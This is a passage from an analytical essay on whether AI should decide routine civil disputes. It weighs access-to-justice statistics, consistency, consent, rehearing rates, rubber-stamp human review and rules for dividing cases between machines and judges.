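4. So for those claims, a machine's decision is better than none.

Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, has long argued that people should compare online courts with existing courts, not ideal ones. McCormack calls American civil justice "a massive market failure" in Jurva's *How Technology Can Help Solve the Access to Justice Crisis*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks economics will make machine decisions in routine cases inevitable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each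 year, including arguments with utility companies and eBay sellers.

Only a fraction of these disputes reach a court. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that the county court received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the figures began in 2009. At the rate of the first half of 2026, the court would receive about 2.2 million claims a year, or one for every seven of Vos's disputes. Some of the other disputes end in a refund, and the rest end when somebody gives up, which court statistics do not record.

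The American evidence has a similar gap. Jurva reports that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their legal problems. People often broaden this figure. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, for example, gives it as the share of all Americans with a civil legal problem who cannot afford help. Neither version measures how many people abandoned a claim. Wolters Kluwer's *Countdown to RIDW25* adds that in 75% of civil cases in US state courts, at least one party has no lawyer.

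Cost can easily stop a small claim. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of winning £400, so the claim is worth £240 on average. If fees, travel and a day's lost wages would cost £250 that they could not recover, they should drop it. A £40 online decision would make it worth bringing. (These figures are invented, but 245,000 of the county court's claims that quarter were for less than £500.)

People who do sue often wait a long time. The median small claim that went to trial took 41 weeks. In the employment tribunals, Lewis Silkin's *Employment Tribunal Delays* (2026) counts 70,000 open single claims in June 2026. The tribunals disposed of 6,100 in the previous three months, while people filed 14,000 new ones. At that rate, clearing the queue would take nearly three years even if nobody filed another claim. Delay also makes the facts harder to find, because witnesses forget things and change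 jobs. A machine that reads the evidence within a month might do better than a judge who hears it two years later, even if the judge is better at weighing evidence.

Cheaper decisions would help companies that bring many claims, as well as people with small grievances. The Ministry of Justice thinks that claims over parking on private land probably drove the recent increase, and a parking company with 10,000 claims would save far more than a motorist with one.

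But automation seems more promising for claims that nobody defends. Of the 368,000 judgments that quarter, about 346,000 (94%) were default judgments. Law Gazette (2026) puts the number of trials at 12,000. As in British Columbia, a default generally means that nobody has weighed the evidence. If a program read the parking company's photographs first and sent doubtful claims to a judge, claims against defendants who don't respond would get more scrutiny than they do now. The program would not replace a human fact-finder, because these cases don't have one.

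Critics worry that automation will leave the poor with decisions made by software while the rich still get human judgment. A company with $2 million at stake will pay for an arbitrator, while a tenant with $900 at stake will get whatever the program decides. Supporters can reply that the system already has two tiers, and that the lower one consists of defaults and abandoned claims. If the program proved to be good, richer parties might choose it too.

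This reply assumes that the number of judges is fixed. The British government credits shorter delays partly to recruiting up to 1,000 judges and tribunal members and funding 74,300 sitting days in the civil courts, according to an earlier Law Gazette (2026) report. With only 241 of its 407 judicial posts filled, Kenya used mediation, remote hearings and drives to clear old cases to cut its backlog of cases more than a year old by 15.8% in a year, to 341,412, according to Radio Generation's *Judiciary cuts case backlog by 15.8pc as 341,412 matters remain pending*. More than half of the remaining cases were over three years old, so these methods are slow. But a government that could rely on a machine would have less reason to pay for them.

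The access argument is therefore convincing for disputes that would otherwise get no decision, and weaker where the alternative is waiting 41 weeks for a judge. It also depends on the third premise. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, says that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without a person. That shows how cheap automated decisions can be, but marketplaces keep them cheap partly by relying on records such as parcel tracking, and checking those records is a different task from interpreting the homeowner's email.

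### The same answer every time

1. People with the same evidence should get the same result.
2. Human decision-makers often disagree about the same evidence.
3. A single program treats identical files identically.
4. So a program would come closer to treating people equally.

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 where people write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them to the facts. The model also gives advisory opinions before anyone acts. Before starting work, the builder could ask whether the homeowner's "go ahead as discussed" would count as an order, learn that it might not, and get her to sign something clearer. Kieffaber also has a product to promote. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy) cites an earlier paper he co-wrote, *We Built Judge.ai.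 And You Should Buy It*, which reported no hallucinations from an AI arbitrator.

The third premise is only roughly true, since current models sometimes give different answers when run on the same file twice. Even if developers fix that, a consistent program that misreads one kind of evidence will misread it every time.

Suppose many different judges decide 1,000 disputes like the builder's, with $18,000 at stake in each. Each judge is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Now suppose one program decides all 1,000 instead, and it treats every "go ahead" email as approval for the extra work. In 50 of the cases the client was writing about another job, so the program gets those 50 wrong and the rest right.

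| | Judges with unrelated errors | One program with one misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | About 50 | 50 |
| Who wrongly loses | Builders and clients, about 25 each if the errors fall evenly | 50 clients |
| Net amount wrongly moved from clients to builders | Close to zero | $900,000 |
| Chance that a client whose email was about another job loses | 5% | 100% |
| Errors repeated if someone else, or the same program, decides the 50 cases again | 2 or 3 | 50 |
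| Errors left after one correction to the program | Not applicable | 0 |

Both versions have an error rate of 5%, so no one could tell them apart by accuracy alone. The program's errors are also likely to become more common, because once builders learn that the phrase wins cases, they will encourage clients to write it.

The last row is the best reply, because a developer who finds the misreading can remove it everywhere, and the tribunal can search for the other 49 emails and reopen those cases. Nobody can correct 50 unrelated lapses by 50 judges at once. But the correction depends on somebody looking for the error, and Robodebt and Michigan's fraud program each repeated a simple averaging mistake thousands of times before their governments stopped them. Human errors are not fully independent either. British courts all started from the same presumption about computers, which is partly why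 they convicted many subpostmasters.

A tribunal could reduce the risk by using programs from different developers and having a person decide cases where they disagree, though programs trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. It also matters who controls the program. Wolters Kluwer's *Can a robojudge be fair?* responds to a 2019 talk by Anyu Lee, who wanted robot judges to decide small cross-border disputes consistently, with a social credit system to enforce the results. It replies that large companies and governments hold most of the data on such disputes and would probably control the robots too. One change to the program could then shift thousands of results in its owner's favour. The article argues instead for software that helps the parties settle and leaves them free to refuse.

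### Choosing a machine

1. People may end a private dispute by any lawful method they both accept, such as appointing an arbitrator or making blind bids.
2. A machine's decision is one more such method.
3. So if both sides choose a machine, the law should let it decide.

McCormack argues people are better off with more options. Vos sees "seemingly no reason of principle" to stop competent commercial parties from agreeing to a procedure like the AAA's. He strongly opposes letting a machine decide the case of someone who has not agreed to it. He says a government might use AI to set your pension, but a court is your last chance to challenge the result. He also thinks a machine can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, although he acknowledges that others disagree.

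But people agree to many contract terms without choosing them. Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar, estimated from a 2017 survey that mandatory arbitration covered more than half of non-union private-sector employees in the United States. If their employers could replace the arbitrator with a program by changing a clause, the employees' consent would mean very little. English law already treats a consumer arbitration clause as unfair if it covers a claim of £5,000 or less, so it would protect the people most likely to have a program decide their case.

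One solution is to count consent only if a person gives it after the dispute has begun. The homeowner would then know that the case depends on her email, and could decide whether she wanted a machine to read it. But this weakens the access argument, because a respondent who expects to lose can refuse the machine and make the claimant wait for the court. Vos expects acceptance to become automatic once people see how much faster and cheaper machines are. That may be true of claimants, but respondents who owe money often benefit from delay.

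The queue also puts pressure on people who agree to an automated decision. Someone who needs the money now may accept one only because a judge would take most of a year. That choice is still reasonable, but it is weak evidence that they trust the machine. Vos wants consent to be "fully informed", so the parties should at least know the program's error rate on disputed facts. Neither party can yet find that out for the AI Arbitrator.

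### A person on request

1. The state owes people the chance of a human decision, but not a human decision at every stage.
2. If a machine decides first and a person rehears the case on request, everyone has that chance.
3. Judges can then spend their time on cases that somebody disputes.
4. So a machine may decide first.

Estonia's reported plan for contract claims would have worked this way. Vos expects human judges to keep deciding final appeals about people's basic rights, but asks whether legislators should preserve a final appeal to a human judge "in every case".

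Appeals protect only the people who use them. In Michigan, only about 7% of fraud findings went through an appeal, although the agency later reversed most of the rest. In 2024/2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal received about 8 requests to cancel a default or non-compliance decision for every 100 such decisions it made in small claims, though some requests may have concerned decisions from earlier years. It granted nearly nine in ten requests. Some people who did nothing must have known that they owed the money, but the high success rate suggests that others would have succeeded if they had asked.

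A simple calculation shows how far take-up matters. Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a share a of the people who wrongly lost ask for a rehearing, and the judge puts right a share s of those cases:

errors corrected = 100 × a × s

If 7% of the people who wrongly lose ask a judge to review the decision, and judges correct 90% of the errors they review, then judges correct about 6 of every 100 errors. A reviewer who checks every draft and catches 40% of the wrong ones corrects 40 of every 100. To match that, about 44% of the people who wrongly lost would have to ask for a judge's review.

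Making appeals easier could raise the figure. The tribunal could charge no fee, put an appeal button next to the decision, explain which finding the result depends on, and allow plenty of time to appeal. Vos points out that machines reach conclusions in seconds while people may need days or months to understand and accept them, so a ten-day deadline that runs from an instant decision might pass before the loser finds anyone to explain it.

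Rehearing cases on request could take more time than reviewing every draft. If 44% of all losers ask, judges must rehear 440 cases, which takes 1,320 hours at three hours each. Spending an hour reviewing every draft would take 1,000 hours. Appeals save time only if people who wrongly lost ask much more often than people who rightly lost. If 44% of the first group and 10% of the second ask, judges must rehear 134 cases, which takes about 400 hours.

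One advantage of disputes about facts is that the parties can recognise a false finding more easily than a legal error. A homeowner may not notice that a program has misapplied a statute, but she knows what she discussed with the builder. Unfortunately, people who lied also know that an appeal might work, and few of the honest Michigan claimants appealed even though they knew this too. A tribunal would probably also have to rehear a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone asked.

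### The reviewer who takes the blame

Human review of every decision can become a formality. Vos says that if a judge receives 1,000 machine decisions, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval". Reviewing them for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or roughly nine working weeks, while spending one minute on each would take about 17 hours. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, an October 2025 speech, he worries that people may eventually be unable to check the machine's suggestions at all.

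Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. If an award misreads the homeowner's email, it carries the arbitrator's name, not the developer's.

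Some critics conclude that it would be more honest to say that a machine decided and to offer an appeal. The homeowner who receives a signed award may see no point in objecting because she thinks a person has read her email carefully. If she were told that no one had read it, she might object at once. The human-washing experiments support part of this argument, since even token review reassured participants.

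But a tribunal can be honest without removing the reviewer. It could state on each award how long the reviewer spent and whether they opened the exhibits. It could also limit the number of drafts per day and accept responsibility for the system's errors, so that the reviewer answers only for what they could have checked. Removing the reviewer means losing whatever corrections they do make. An appeal that 7% of people use can also give false comfort, since a tribunal can point to it whenever someone complains about an error.

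The case for automation is strongest where reviewers could never have done the job. If the budget allows one minute per case, openly automating the decision and offering a free appeal is better than having a reviewer sign off on it. If there is an hour per case, automation is probably not better, at least for a file as small as the builder's.

### Dividing cases between machine and person

Courts could divide decisions between AI and judges in several ways that fall between full automation and a judge in every case. Lord Briggs (2026), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, wants courts to develop procedural rules for AI in advance instead of reacting piecemeal. The details of these rules matter because parties will adjust their behaviour to get the decision-maker they prefer. The table compares four possible rules in the builder's case.

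| Rule | Who decides whether she ordered the work? | How a party could get a person | How a party could avoid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decides claims up to $25,000 | The machine | The homeowner files a large counterclaim, if the rule counts it | A builder with a bigger claim drops part of it |
| A machine decides documents-only cases | The machine | The homeowner asks to testify or call a witness | Both sides rely on written statements |
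| A machine decides only on agreed facts | A person | Either side denies a fact | Both sides sign a statement of agreed facts |
| A person decides contested readings of exhibits | A person, on that question only | The homeowner names the email and says what else it meant | The builder stops relying on the email |

A value ceiling is easy to apply and limits the harm from any one mistake, provided everyone knows what it is. Vos could not tell whether the AAA's ceiling was $25,000 or $50,000. But the size of a claim doesn't indicate how hard the evidence is to interpret, and $4,800 can matter more to a family than $50,000 does to a developer.

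The documents-only rule makes more sense technically, since the machine and the person would see the same material. But the builder's file has little of the evidence that a hearing might supply. If a tiler overheard the conversation on site, the homeowner should be able to move the case to a human decision-maker by naming the tiler as a witness. She should have to name someone, because otherwise every reluctant respondent would soon want a hearing.

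Limiting machines to agreed facts avoids most of the problems with interpreting evidence. Vos thinks automation may start with calculations such as personal injury damages, and he cites a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, that recommends considering algorithms for compensation claims. The calculation may be close to mechanical once the severity of the injury is established, but the parties often dispute the severity. The rule would also prevent the machine from deciding the builder's main question, leaving it perhaps to calculate interest. And because a party could get a human decision-maker simply by denying a fact, the tribunal would need to make people explain their denials and penalise false ones.

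Referring only contested exhibits to a person is more precise. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already has part of what this requires, because its human arbitrator can see the parties' feedback on the software's summaries, according to its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. A tribunal could treat some of that feedback as a request for referral and leave the rest of the case to the machine. The homeowner would have to identify the email, say that it was about the next stage of the original job, and explain why that changes the result. A person would then read the original email and both statements, without seeing the machine's interpretation, and decide what the email meant.

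Referral would still use a good deal of judges' time. In the county court, defendants contested 82,000 claims between April and June 2026. If parties got a referral in 15% of them, judges would have about 12,000 questions to decide, as many as there were trials that quarter. Reading one email takes much less time than a trial, so this might be manageable. The need is also growing. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) recorded 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 trials in the last quarter of 2025, so defended claims rose over the next six months while trials fell slightly.

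The program could screen the requests by testing whether the disputed reading changes the result. In the earlier example with invented ratios, the builder had a 60% chance of being right if the email was about the extra work and 33% if it was about another job. The result changes, so the question should go to a person. If the parties disagreed only about whether the builder's late invoice was suspicious, his chance would be 60% on the homeowner's view and 75% on his own. He would win either way, so the program could continue without asking a person. This would work only if the program got the other ratios roughly right. It could also test only the readings that somebody had suggested, so it would not learn about the other job from a homeowner who never replied.
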